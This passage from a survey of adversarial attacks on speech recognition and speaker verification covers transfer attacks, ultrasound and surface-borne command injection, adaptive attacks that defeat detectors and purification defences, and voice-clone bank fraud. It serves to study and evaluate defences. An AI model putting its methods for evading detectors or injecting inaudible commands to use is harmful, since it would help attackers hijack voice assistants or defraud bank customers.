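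Pretraining seems to be the cause. A version of wav2vec 2.0 without pretraining might have resisted the attacks only because it was less accurate, so Olivier and colleagues compared it with a pretrained version fine-tuned on ten hours of transcribed speech. Both had word error rates of about 11% on clean speech. Perturbations from two larger pretrained models reproduced about 43% of the characters in the target text on the pretrained version and 7% to 11% on the version without pretraining. This is probably because pretraining leads different networks to learn similar features, so a perturbation that exploits those features in one will affect the others.

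In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a model that a company has fine-tuned from a public one and kept secret. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. They computed perturbations at 27 dB on the public originals, without querying the fine-tuned versions. The altered files raised the fine-tuned versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The average on the originals was 136%, but a transcript is useless at either level.

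When Nafez and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish speech, the word error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. Some of the failures would also be hard to spot because the output is fluent. For example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitling credit and a thank-you for watching.

Shared pretrained models have therefore made it easier for an attacker to ruin a transcript without access to the target model. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret gives little protection if the attacker can guess which public model they came from. There is much weaker evidence that such an attacker can choose the words in the transcript. Nafez and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, used a new perturbation for each recording, and did not play the audio through the air. In the 2022 experiment,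 the models reproduced only part of the target.

### Tests on commercial services and devices

Attackers can also query the target and learn from its replies. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares several such attacks with others that make no queries while preparing the sound. The earliest, by Taori and colleagues, dates from 2018. The rates are approximate, and a dash means no successful attack.

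| Attack | Information used from the target | Queries | Success as a file | Success over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Prediction scores | 300,000 | 40% | – |
| Devil's Whisper | Confidence scores | 1,500 | 60% | 50% |
| Occam | Final transcript | 10,000 | 100% | – |
| KENKU | None | More than 0 | 70% | 80% |
| NI-Occam | None | 0 | – | 50% |
| TransAudio | None | 0 | 30% | – |
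| Fang and colleagues | None | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Most of these attacks worked on commercial services or devices, but Taori and colleagues' did not. *ALIF* (2024), a paper on cheaper attacks on speech services, notes that most commercial services return only the final transcript, so attacks that need scores can't be used on them. Occam was the first attack to work without scores, but it was expensive. Companies charge for queries, and at one per second, the 300,000 queries in the first row would take about three and a half days.

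An attack can also fail if the user is talking at the same time. *PhantomSound* (2023) describes a query-efficient attack that accounts for this. The paper demonstrates the attack over the air on speech services from Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, and on five voice-controlled devices or interfaces, including Google Home and Amazon Alexa.

Fang and colleagues report the strongest results, with every attack succeeding on four online services and two commercial voice assistants. They start with synthetic speech of the command, lower its volume as far as they can while several public recognisers still transcribe it, and then refine it on all those recognisers together. They chose recognisers with different designs so that the refinement can't rely on the quirks of one.

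This starting point probably explains much of the success, because recognisers are built to transcribe speech and a faint spoken command is still speech. The perturbation averaged about 8% of the recording's amplitude on the online services and 16% over the air. Those levels are much lower than in Chen and colleagues' test, but a person in the room might still notice a quiet voice under the music. In that case, the device has arguably made no mistake. A score of 100% on two devices is also weak evidence about the many others on sale.

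These tests on devices date from 2024 or earlier. Companies can update a service without telling anyone, so a rate measured in 2020 or 2024 may be wrong for the current product of the same name. The more recent AudioHijack tests on hosted models used files, so they don't show what would happen in a living room.

### Attacks on the features and the microphone

Signal-processing attacks don't need the network's gradient. They exploit the step that turns sound into features, which discards details that engineers consider unimportant. Two recordings that sound quite different to a person can therefore produce nearly the same features. Many recognisers extract similar features, so these attacks transfer well between them.

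One such attack turned commands into sounds that people took for noise. It needed about ten queries and a few seconds of preparation, and Abdullah and colleagues record that it worked on 12 systems from about 30 centimetres away. Another attack, Kenansville, makes a recogniser transcribe speech wrongly, though people can still understand it. It needed about 15 queries, worked on six systems, and was the only attack in Abdullah and colleagues' table that researchers had tested through a telephone network.

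An attacker using Kenansville can't choose the transcript, so it would be useless for giving orders to a bank. It would suit callers who want to keep their conversation out of an automated surveillance system, since they don't need access to the model or to know whether the attack worked. *ALIF* mentions a later telephone attack, TAINT, which uses gradient estimation and is designed to work over internet calls.

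Ultrasound attacks exploit the microphone instead. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the incoming sound $s$, but a real one adds a small squared term:

$$\text{output} \approx A s + B s^2$$

Suppose the attacker uses a spoken command $v(t)$ to vary the strength of a tone too high for people to hear, so that $s(t) = (1+v(t))\cos(2\pi f t)$. Squaring gives

$$B s^2 = \frac{B}{2}\,(1 + 2v + v^2)\,\big(1 + \cos(4\pi f t)\big)$$

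The microphone's own filter removes the very high frequencies but leaves $Bv$, the command itself, although nobody in the room heard anything. The recogniser then transcribes the command correctly, so a more robust network would not prevent the attack.

*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the ranges of earlier attacks through the air as 1.75 metres for DolphinAttack, 3.5 for BackDoor and 7.62 for LipRead. Obstacles also block the sound. Light Commands, which uses a laser that microphones pick up as if it were sound, worked from 110 metres, but it needs expensive equipment and a clear view of the microphone.

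SUAD avoids obstacles by sending the ultrasound through a solid surface. The attacker hides a small transmitter under a table where the victim usually puts a phone. Different frequencies travel through a tabletop at different speeds, so parts of a command arrive at different times. An earlier attack, SurfingAttack, also used solid surfaces but didn't correct for this distortion. Liu and colleagues do, and they also clone the victim's voice from about five seconds of speech, in case the assistant checks who is speaking. The median success rate for activating the assistant was above 89.8% on six smartphones.

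That is a high rate for commercial hardware, but the attacker must first get to the underside of the right table. Even after activating an assistant, the attacker may need a passcode to make a payment or open private files.

### How much to discount laboratory success rates

How much to discount a reported attack depends on how the sound reaches the model, whether the attacker can get a closely related model, and who is listening. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, for perturbations that worked when the attacker had full access to the model and supplied the audio as a file.

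| Application | Discount |
|---|---|
| Transcribing or moderating uploaded recordings | Small for ruining a transcript if the model has a known public ancestor, large for choosing the words |
| Audio language models that process recordings | Small for open models, larger for their relatives, unknown for the rest |
| Smart speakers and phone assistants | At least half in most cases |
| Telephone voice authentication | Nearly all |
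| Alarms and sound detection | Uncertain, but smaller if nobody is nearby |
| Noise suppression for live speech | Nearly all |

For attacks on smart speakers, a 50% success rate over the air is a reasonable starting estimate, even when the attacker knows the model. TimbreAdv and Protopopov's attack on wav2vec 2.0 both worked half the time or less over the air, and several attacks on commercial systems whose models are secret also reached about 50%. A better method can raise the rate to 100%, at least on two devices, as Fang and colleagues report. The 50% estimate doesn't apply to ultrasound and laser attacks, because researchers already measure their success on real hardware.

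A perturbation with robust, speech-like features is better at surviving both playback over the air and transfer to an unknown model, so it would be a mistake to halve the attack's success rate once for each obstacle, as if the two were independent. Making a perturbation more robust also makes it louder, though, which matters more in a living room, where a family may notice a strange sound under the music, than in an empty warehouse.

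This makes alarms the hardest case to judge. The attacks on sound event detection described earlier were white-box and used audio files rather than sound played through the air, which is a reason to expect them to work much less well on a real alarm. But a burglar could use a much louder perturbation, and an attack developed on another model may transfer more easily to a classifier that gives a single answer than to a speech recogniser. The burglar would still have to line up the perturbation with the sound of the breaking glass, which nobody can record in advance.

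Attacks on noise suppression face the same problem when the speech is live, so only attacks on pre-recorded messages, such as evacuation orders, deserve a smaller discount.

Estimates of the risk from adversarial perturbations should drop most for telephone authentication, because the bank's model is secret and the phone line removes part of the signal. A bank shouldn't lower its estimate as much for cloned voices, which need no access to the model and probably survive the phone line better.

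## How well defences hold up

A noisy room, a telephone line or a model the attack was not designed for can spoil a perturbation by accident. Developers can also protect a system on purpose, and most of their methods for audio fall into four families: training the model on adversarial examples, cleaning the sound before the model receives it, monitoring the model's outputs for signs of an attack, and adding random noise in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

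Judging a defence requires three measures of the system's accuracy: on ordinary recordings, under an attack that ignores the defence, and under an adaptive attack. The first matters because any loss of accuracy on ordinary recordings affects the system every day, even if nobody attacks it. The other two can differ greatly. An attacker who ignores the defence computes the perturbation $\eta$ for a recording $x$ using only the undefended model $f$, and almost any later change to the sound may make the attack fail. An adaptive attacker treats the defence $C$ as part of the model and computes the perturbation on $f(C(x+\eta))$. Assuming that the attacker knows the defence is pessimistic for a bank that keeps its methods secret, but realistic for open software.

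### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct answer. The inner part searches for the most damaging perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the correct answer. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual.

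Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, wrote that efforts to apply adversarial training to speech recognition had been limited. Their example, from 2018, trained against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, which gives much weaker protection than training against an iterative attack. Fine-tuning a finished recogniser on adversarial examples takes less computation. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) did this to test whether its own attack would still work, and also notes the usual loss of accuracy on clean speech.

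More recently, Liao and colleagues tried several attacks on adversarially trained versions of Whisper small. They concluded that the usual attacks on the sound wave fit the assumptions behind existing defences, while their own attack, which alters speech features and then rebuilds the sound, still worked. They treated the defended models as black boxes, so the test was not adaptive, and an attacker who knew the models' weights could do at least as well. The result is plausible, since there is no particular reason to expect training on one kind of perturbation to protect a model against another.

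Some developers need protection only from attacks built on the public model that they fine-tuned. Nafez and colleagues designed the defence TransferBreaker for this situation and tested it against perturbations computed on the public model, at 17 to 37 dB. That is a sensible test for a company that keeps its weights secret, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had stolen them.

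### Cleaning the sound

A perturbation depends on fine details of the sound wave, so developers can try to destroy those details before the model processes the recording. The simplest methods are filtering, MP3 compression and adding a little random noise. In a more elaborate method, developers add noise to drown out the perturbation, then clean the recording with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step.

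Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested whether the protection from that procedure comes from adding noise or from removing it. They attacked a speaker verification model with perturbations more than 30 dB below the speech, which raised its equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. Adding noise and then removing it lowered the rate to 3.85%, while adding noise alone lowered it to 4.05% in less than a tenth of the time. They therefore dropped the removal step and trained a small network to predict suitable noise for each recording.

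| Defence | Ordinary recordings | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| Diffusion, with noise removal | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Against the attack that ignores the defence, random noise works as well as anything in the table and takes almost no computation. Under the adaptive attack, it gives little protection. At about the same noise strength, the equal error rate is 42% with noise alone and 10% with the removal step added. The step had seemed redundant, but this suggests it may matter, at least for a defender who hasn't trained a network to choose the noise. However, the step may only make the gradient harder to follow, in which case a better attack would undo the benefit.

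Even the best defences in the table leave an equal error rate seven to nine times the normal rate. The adaptive test used one attack with 50 steps, while some of the ordinary attacks ran for 200, so the true rates could be higher. Bai and colleagues also adapted only the white-box attacks. FakeBob is an attack that needs only the system's scores. Random noise cut its success rate from 76.6% to 3.1%, but nobody had redesigned it to cope with the noise.

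Neural codecs are another way to clean sound. They round the features of the sound to entries in a codebook, then round the remainder with a second codebook, and so on. Using fewer codebooks removes more of the perturbation but also more of the speech. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three codecs in front of Whisper base and a version of wav2vec 2.0.

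Whisper's word error rate was 5.25% on clean speech and 38.5% under an ordinary untargeted attack that changed each sample by at most 0.001. Passing the attacked recordings through a neural codec reduced the error rate to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while MP3 and Opus, which use an older kind of compression, reduced it to about 19% to 20%. The attack hurt wav2vec 2.0 much less, and MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, raising the model's error rate from 10% to about 17%. Neural codecs often worked best against this attack with a medium number of codebooks.

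An adaptive attacker has to get a gradient through the codec's rounding, which has none. The common workaround is to compute the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged. Prescott and colleagues tried this with perturbations up to five times as large as before, and Whisper's error rate was only about 7% with each codec. The low error rate was a sign of a bad attack rather than an excellent defence. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it, so an adaptive attack with a larger budget should never do less damage than an ordinary one.

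Their second adaptive attack replaces the rounding with a weighted average of all the entries $c_j$ in the codebook. For features $r$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\|r-c_j\|^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\|r-c_k\|^2/\tau\right)}$$

Nearby entries get the most weight in the average, which approaches true rounding as the attacker lowers $\tau$. The gradient now reflects which entries are close enough to switch to. This attack did substantially more damage than the ordinary one when the codec had a small or medium number of codebooks, and it largely removed the advantage of the medium setting. A developer who had tuned the codec against the ordinary attack might have picked the wrong setting. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune $\tau$ for each codec, so an attacker who did might do more damage. They left targeted attacks for later work.

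Codecs were also less useful in Bai and colleagues' tests on speaker verification. Under the same ordinary attack, three codecs left equal error rates of 9% to 19%, while random noise reduced the rate to 3.8%.

Defenders can adapt too, if they know which attack to expect. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) compared defenders with no, partial and good knowledge of the attack, and all three reduced its effect on speaker recognition. Operators seldom control which attack they face, so the result for defenders with no knowledge of it is the most relevant.

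### Detecting unstable outputs

Detectors try to recognise an attack without altering the recording. Many rely on adversarial examples being fragile. A change that hardly affects ordinary speech may, when made to an adversarial example, push the model back towards the right answer, or towards nonsense.

Pizarro and colleagues used the computer's number format as the harmless change. They run a recogniser in $K$ formats and average the word error rate between each pair of transcripts:

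$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{WER}\big(f_i(x),\, f_j(x)\big)$$

In a hypothetical example, an attacker alters a recording so that a speech recogniser using 32-bit numbers transcribes it as a command to open a door. The operator then reruns the recogniser on the same recording using two 16-bit number formats.

| Number format | Transcript |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | open the front door now |
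| First 16-bit format | open the front more now |
| Second 16-bit format | often we want more noise |

The 32-bit transcript differs from one 16-bit transcript in one word out of five (20%) and from the other in all five (100%). The two 16-bit transcripts differ from each other in four words (80%). The score is the average of these, about 67%. An ordinary recording usually gives three identical transcripts and a score of zero. For one recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0, ordinary recordings had a mean score of 0.17% and a standard deviation of 1.75%, so 67% stands out clearly.

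The same arithmetic shows that false alarms are more likely for short commands than for dictation. If the transcript from one format has one wrong word in a harmless five-word command, the score is 13%, more than seven standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold at three standard deviations would flag the command. In dictation, one wrong word in fifty barely changes the score.

This defence barely reduces accuracy. Whisper's word error rate on clean English audiobooks stayed at about 2% in every format. Pizarro and colleagues measure detection by the chance that an attacked recording scores higher than an ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.91 to 0.95 for recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0 and 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper. An earlier detector, DistriBlock, reached 0.94 to 0.99 overall and did better on every recogniser they tried except one older design. However, it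 needs the probabilities the recogniser gives to each possible word.

The adaptive attack optimises the perturbation for all three formats at once. Every attack succeeded, and on German recordings the detection figure fell from 0.86–0.94 to about 0.48, no better than guessing. DistriBlock's figure fell from about 0.96 to 0.69. One combination of the two detectors also did no better than guessing, but the attacker had to add far more noise, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short frames, from about 18 dB to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB.

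Pizarro and colleagues argue that a person would easily notice noise that loud. That helps when somebody hears the recording, but nobody listens to the recordings sent to an automated transcription service. The service could reject very noisy recordings, but it would then also reject calls from customers on a busy street.

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test described here of an attack detector for speaker recognition. The detector alters copies of a recording in six ways, including added noise, echo, compression and deleted fragments, and measures how much the speaker model's score changes. A classifier then flags recordings whose scores change in an unusual way. It is trained only on ordinary speech, so it isn't tied to any particular attack.

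On a speaker verification task, FraudWhistler raised the share of attacks that failed from 16.6% to 97.6%. It also reduced the share of genuine recordings handled correctly from 99.7% to 94.3%, so about one genuine attempt in 18 failed, which a bank's customers would notice.

FraudWhistler's abstract reports 98.7% accuracy in detecting attacks, but that figure is the share of attacks that failed, averaged across three tasks. It includes attacks that the detector missed but that didn't fool the speaker model. The detector itself flagged between 86% and 94% of attacks, though a bank arguably cares about how many fail for either reason.

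The abstract's "worst case" accuracy of 84% against an adaptive attacker needs even more care, because it applies only when people are also listening. The attacker looks for a perturbation that keeps the score steady under all six alterations. Louder perturbations beat FraudWhistler more often, but people also notice them more. Wang and colleagues had 31 volunteers listen to attacked recordings and defined the worst case as the loudness at which the volunteers and FraudWhistler did equally well. When the perturbation was louder, with a signal-to-noise ratio below 15 dB, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time, so the relevant accuracy for a telephone line with no human listener is nearer 25% than 84%.

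When the researchers played ordinary attacks through a loudspeaker, at least 97% of them failed against FraudWhistler at every distance. This was partly due to the room conditions, since at least 95% of the attacks failed without any defence when background noise was at 60 dB.

Bai and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by comparing the speaker model's scores before and after cleaning. With a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine recordings, they caught 96.6% of attacks using learned noise and 94.6% using random noise. They didn't test the detector against an adaptive attack. When they evaluated cleaning, random noise had looked as good as learned noise until they ran that test.

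### Guarantees from added noise

The last family aims at certified robustness, usually through a method called randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. A perturbation much smaller than the noise hardly changes the mixture of noisy copies, so it can hardly change the vote. If the winning answer appears with probability at least $p$, no perturbation smaller than

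$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 when $p$ is 50% and about 1.3 when it is 90%. Size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Voting works badly for whole sentences. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. They instead took a vote on each word across 16 copies, and fine-tuned the recogniser on noisy speech. They tested DeepSpeech 2, a successor to the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked. The table gives results under targeted attacks that took the defence into account.

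| Defence | Word error rate without an attack | Signal-to-noise ratio of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Voting, weaker noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| Voting, stronger noise | 14% | 8 dB |

The defence didn't stop the attacks, which still produced nearly all of the attacker's chosen words. But it forced the perturbations to be louder, from about 4% of the speech's amplitude to 40%, which would be hard to hide from anyone in the room. The defence also led to six more wrong words in every hundred.

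Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcripts. If noisy copies of a recording usually give transcripts close to a particular sentence, they will still do so more than half the time after any small enough perturbation of the recording. But confirming this for one recording takes thousands of runs of the recogniser, so Olivier and Raj don't regard it as practical for large models.

Systems that give a single label are easier to certify. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) correctly classified about 92% of one-second clips of spoken keywords, and 66% to 69% of five-second clips of environmental sounds, with some guarantee of robustness, however small. They ran no attacks, but such a guarantee also covers adaptive attacks, so the missing test matters less than it would for a detector.

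The guarantees cover only extremely quiet perturbations. For the keywords, the median certified perturbation was between 66 and 84 dB below the speech, depending on how much noise the system added. At 66 dB below, a perturbation has about 0.05% of the speech's amplitude. The attack that made the largest Whisper model get a third of its words wrong used a perturbation 40 dB below the speech, which has 20 times that amplitude.

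The published figures imply that the model gave the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies of the median keyword, which makes $R$ about $3.2\sigma$. A million copies in perfect agreement would raise $R$ by only about a third. The noise has a total size of about $\sigma\sqrt{16{,}000}$, or $126\sigma$, so the guarantee covers only perturbations up to about 1/40 the size of the noise. Certifying a keyword against an attack at 40 dB would therefore take noise at about 40% of the speech's amplitude, and the model would still have to give the same answer almost every time. Longer clips need even louder noise for the same protection because the noise adds up over more samples.

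Certificates are also easy to misread. Park and colleagues raised the certified share for environmental sounds from 65.5% to 68.4% by adding the noise to the spectrogram, but that guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram and doesn't translate into one about the sound itself. The formula also limits only the total size of a change. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) found that smoothing worked well in speaker recognition tests against attacks that limit the peak instead, but without a guarantee. No certificate of this kind covers a cloned voice, because it is too different from the original recording.

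### Is there a shared benchmark?

The experiments on defences are hard to compare because each team chose its own models, recordings and loudness. Pizarro and colleagues attacked 100 recordings at a time, Prescott and colleagues up to 1,000, and Bai and colleagues used 4,000 pairs of voices. Image researchers have had shared robustness benchmarks for years, including one that Croce and colleagues released in 2020, so developers can compare a new model with older ones.

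The nearest equivalent for speech recognition is Speech Robust Bench, by Shah and colleagues. Its tests include two kinds of untargeted attack. One computes a separate perturbation for each recording, and the other finds a single perturbation to use on all of them. The increases are in percentage points, averaged over several loudness levels.

| Model | Word error rate on clean English | Increase, one perturbation per recording | Increase, one perturbation for all |
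|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (largest RNN-T version) | 5.9% | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The two attacks rank the models in nearly opposite orders, which a single score for adversarial robustness would hide. Whisper base is the weakest of these models against the first attack and the strongest against the second, and the reverse is true of wav2vec 2.0.

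The 2.7 points for Whisper base also make it look more resistant to reusable sounds than it is. The model withstood the benchmark's attack, but the muting clip described earlier, which is also reusable, left more than 99% of its transcripts empty. A benchmark will miss weaknesses that its list of attacks doesn't cover, so somebody has to keep adding to the list.

The better-known ranking of speech recognisers, the Open ASR Leaderboard, uses only natural recordings. Canary ranked first on it when Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, but fifth in their own tests without attacks. Newer robustness tests also seem to use mainly natural conditions. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) adds random noise and room echo to recordings, and says these match the changes used in recent benchmarks.

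Shah and colleagues scored the models themselves, so their results don't show that developers have adopted the benchmark. None of the 2026 defence experiments described here uses it. Speech therefore has a benchmark that includes attacks, but there is little sign that anyone routinely scores new models on it.

Researchers share software for making attacks. Olivier and Raj released a package in 2022, and Pizarro and colleagues followed its implementation four years later. For speaker recognition, *NCCR* (2025) generated its attacks with the SpeakerGuard platform. Shared code makes it more likely that two teams mean the same thing when they name an attack, although they can still choose different recordings and limits.

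A benchmark for defences would be harder to build than one for models, because a fixed set of recordings can't test defences developed after the recordings were made. Researchers haven't settled on a standard attack either. When Nafez and colleagues compared attacks on their own defence, an adaptive-step version of the usual iterative method beat AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks from image research, in most settings. The codec experiments also show that an attack can take a defence into account and still be too weak to test it. Organisers would need people to keep attacking the entries after publication, and would have to lower a defence's score whenever an attack on it succeeded.

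## Incidents, audits and rules for deployed systems

A bank that tests its own telephone line with cloned voices has little reason to tell outsiders what it learns about its defences. Kamel and colleagues found that banks and call centres rarely publish the results of internal audits, and that academic case studies of live systems are scarce. For deployed systems they therefore relied largely on press reports, market research and vendors' announcements. They treat these sources as evidence of what companies have installed and which incidents people have reported, but not of how well an attack works.

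That rule is sensible, but the survey doesn't always follow it. It says that "independent security audits" have shown that cloned voices can get into banks' live systems, but gives no success rate or number of attempts. It later cites one of the two references for this claim again, as one of the "high-profile reports" of successful deepfake attacks. A journalist can write a story about a single successful attack, but an audit should also count the attacks that failed.

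### How widely organisations use voice checks

Even basic figures on use can be misleading. Kamel and colleagues write that voice identification at the Bank of Ireland processes about 11,000 customer calls a day, after an investment of €34 million. But the bank gave 11,000 as the average number of calls it receives each day for any reason, and the €34 million was for new telephone and customer-record systems, with voice biometrics as only one feature. The bank later listed voice biometrics among the results of its three-year strategy, so the feature seems to have gone ahead, but the voice check could handle far fewer than 11,000 calls a day.

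Australian government agencies have given firmer numbers, though they are old. By February 2018, the tax office had 3.4 million voiceprints and had used the system to verify more than 4.8 million interactions since 2015, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*. That is about 1.4 interactions per voiceprint, so many people who enrolled must have rarely used the system. Services Australia, the welfare and child support agency, had enrolled 1.2 million people by March 2020, according to agency answers to the senate reported in iTnews' *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million*. The tax office was still inviting callers to enrol in January 2026, according to ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026).

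Banks are still buying these systems too. Biometric Update's *AI fraud drives banks toward biometric identity defenses* cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which 32% of banking executives said they already used AI-enabled biometrics to secure payments and access, and 72% planned to within three years. Those figures aren't specific to voice. The same article describes a credit union that is about to install IllumaSHIELD, a voice authentication product that offers deepfake detection as an optional extra. A bank's customers can't easily find out whether it paid for the deepfake detection in such a product.

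### Frauds in which a voice deceived a person

The largest recent fraud using a cloned voice involved no voice check. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to make the transfers, and Fideuram lost €95 million.

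According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. The account comes from two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The sources said authorities had recovered about €53 million and about €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

A similar fraud in Switzerland was reported in January 2026. Over two weeks of phone calls, someone who sounded like a trusted business partner persuaded an entrepreneur in the canton of Schwyz to send several million francs to an account in Asia, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*.

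The table adds some earlier cases, mostly from Kamel and colleagues. The 2025 case appears to be part of a wider scheme described in ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025), in which callers faked the voice of Italy's defence minister and asked business owners for money to free kidnapped journalists.

| Year | Who was deceived | Who the fraudsters impersonated | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
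| 2019 | Executive of a British energy company | A German chief executive | €220,000 |
| 2020 | A bank in the United Arab Emirates | A company director | About $35 million |
| 2024 | Employee of the engineering firm Arup | Several executives, on a video call | $25 million |
| 2025 | Italian businessman | A government minister | Nearly €1 million, later recovered |
| 2026 | Swiss entrepreneur | A business partner | Several million francs |
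| 2026 | Chairman of Fideuram | A lawyer by voice, a chief executive by text | €95 million, over half recovered |

The 2019, 2020 and 2024 cases show that criminals can obtain convincing voice clones and are willing to use them. They don't support Kamel and colleagues' conclusion that weaknesses in voice authentication are now "active vectors for large-scale financial fraud", because the survey's accounts of them describe deceived people and don't mention an automatic voice check. Even a bank with a perfect speaker verification model could lose money in this way. Calling the supposed chief executive back on a known number would probably help more.

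It is also hard to tell how many frauds used a cloned voice, since victims can't be expected to know whether they heard one. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence zfalšuje hlas bankovního poradce k nerozeznání*, Czech police usually don't say whether a caller used an AI clone or imitated a banker convincingly in some other way.

National statistics are inconclusive. The FBI's latest annual report on internet crime was the first to count AI-related complaints separately, and it recorded more than 22,000, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka dolandırıcılığı geçen yıl dünyaya 442 milyar dolar kaybettirdi*. Losses from these complaints were over $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime in the report. The AI category covers more than voices, and the count depends on victims realising that AI was involved.

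Some criminals use cloned voices to fake a record of consent, which doesn't require fooling anybody during a live call or passing a speaker check. Britain's National Trading Standards has warned of callers who conduct a "lifestyle survey" by phone, clone the voice of the person who answers and use the clone to simulate consent to a direct debit. The Independent's *How criminals are cloning your voice with AI* explains that the recording then serves as "proof" that the victim agreed to the payments. The clone only has to convince whoever checks the recording if the victim complains, and many victims don't know that anything is wrong. A countermeasure could help, but the company would have to run it on stored recordings as well as on incoming calls.

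### Journalists' tests of live voice checks

The best public evidence that a cloned voice can pass a bank's automatic check comes from reporters who tried it on their own accounts. Reporters were already testing such systems before cloning tools were good enough to fool them. In 2017, a BBC reporter enrolled in HSBC's voice ID, and his non-identical twin got into the account by phone (Biometric Update, *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*). HSBC said it would look at ways to make the system more sensitive.

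In February 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice recorded five minutes of his own speech and used a free ElevenLabs service to clone his voice. After adjusting the clone to give it a more natural rhythm, he used it to get into his Lloyds Bank account, where he could see his balances and recent transactions and transfers, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.

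Vahl ran the most informative test, described in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, a BBC report that Devlin (2024) covered in November 2024 in *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems*. An expert cloned Vahl's voice from a radio interview and made the clone say "my voice is my password". The clone passed the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. Vahl first played it through studio speakers in the office, and later got the same result at home with an ordinary iPad.

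In those calls, the cloned voice passed even after going through a loudspeaker, the phone's microphone and the telephone line, conditions that laboratory studies of cloned voices had mostly left out. The calls also show that an attacker may not need the victim's cooperation to get a good sample, at least if the victim has been on the radio.

But Vahl called from her registered phone number, which Santander's system recognised before it asked for her voice. She points out that a criminal would therefore have needed to steal her phone and keep it unlocked. The Czech article explains that criminals can also fake the number that appears on a victim's screen, but the BBC's test didn't examine whether they could fake a customer's number well enough to fool Santander.

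These tests show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. They cover only four banks, and possibly fewer separate systems, since Halifax and Lloyds belong to the same group. A reporter whose clone fails may drop the story, so published tests probably overstate the success rate. The reporters also had a great deal of help from the victim. They knew where the account was, could supply any detail the bank asked for, and could try again without risking prosecution.

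### What the banks said

Santander told the BBC that it had "not seen any fraud as a result of the use of voice ID". That may well be true, but the bank would see such fraud only if it traced a theft back to the voice check. Vahl describes a woman who trusted a criminal because he knew about transactions on her account. If a criminal used a cloned voice to learn such details and then phoned the customer, the bank would probably record the theft as deception of a customer, and its statistics would not show that the fraud had started at the voice check.

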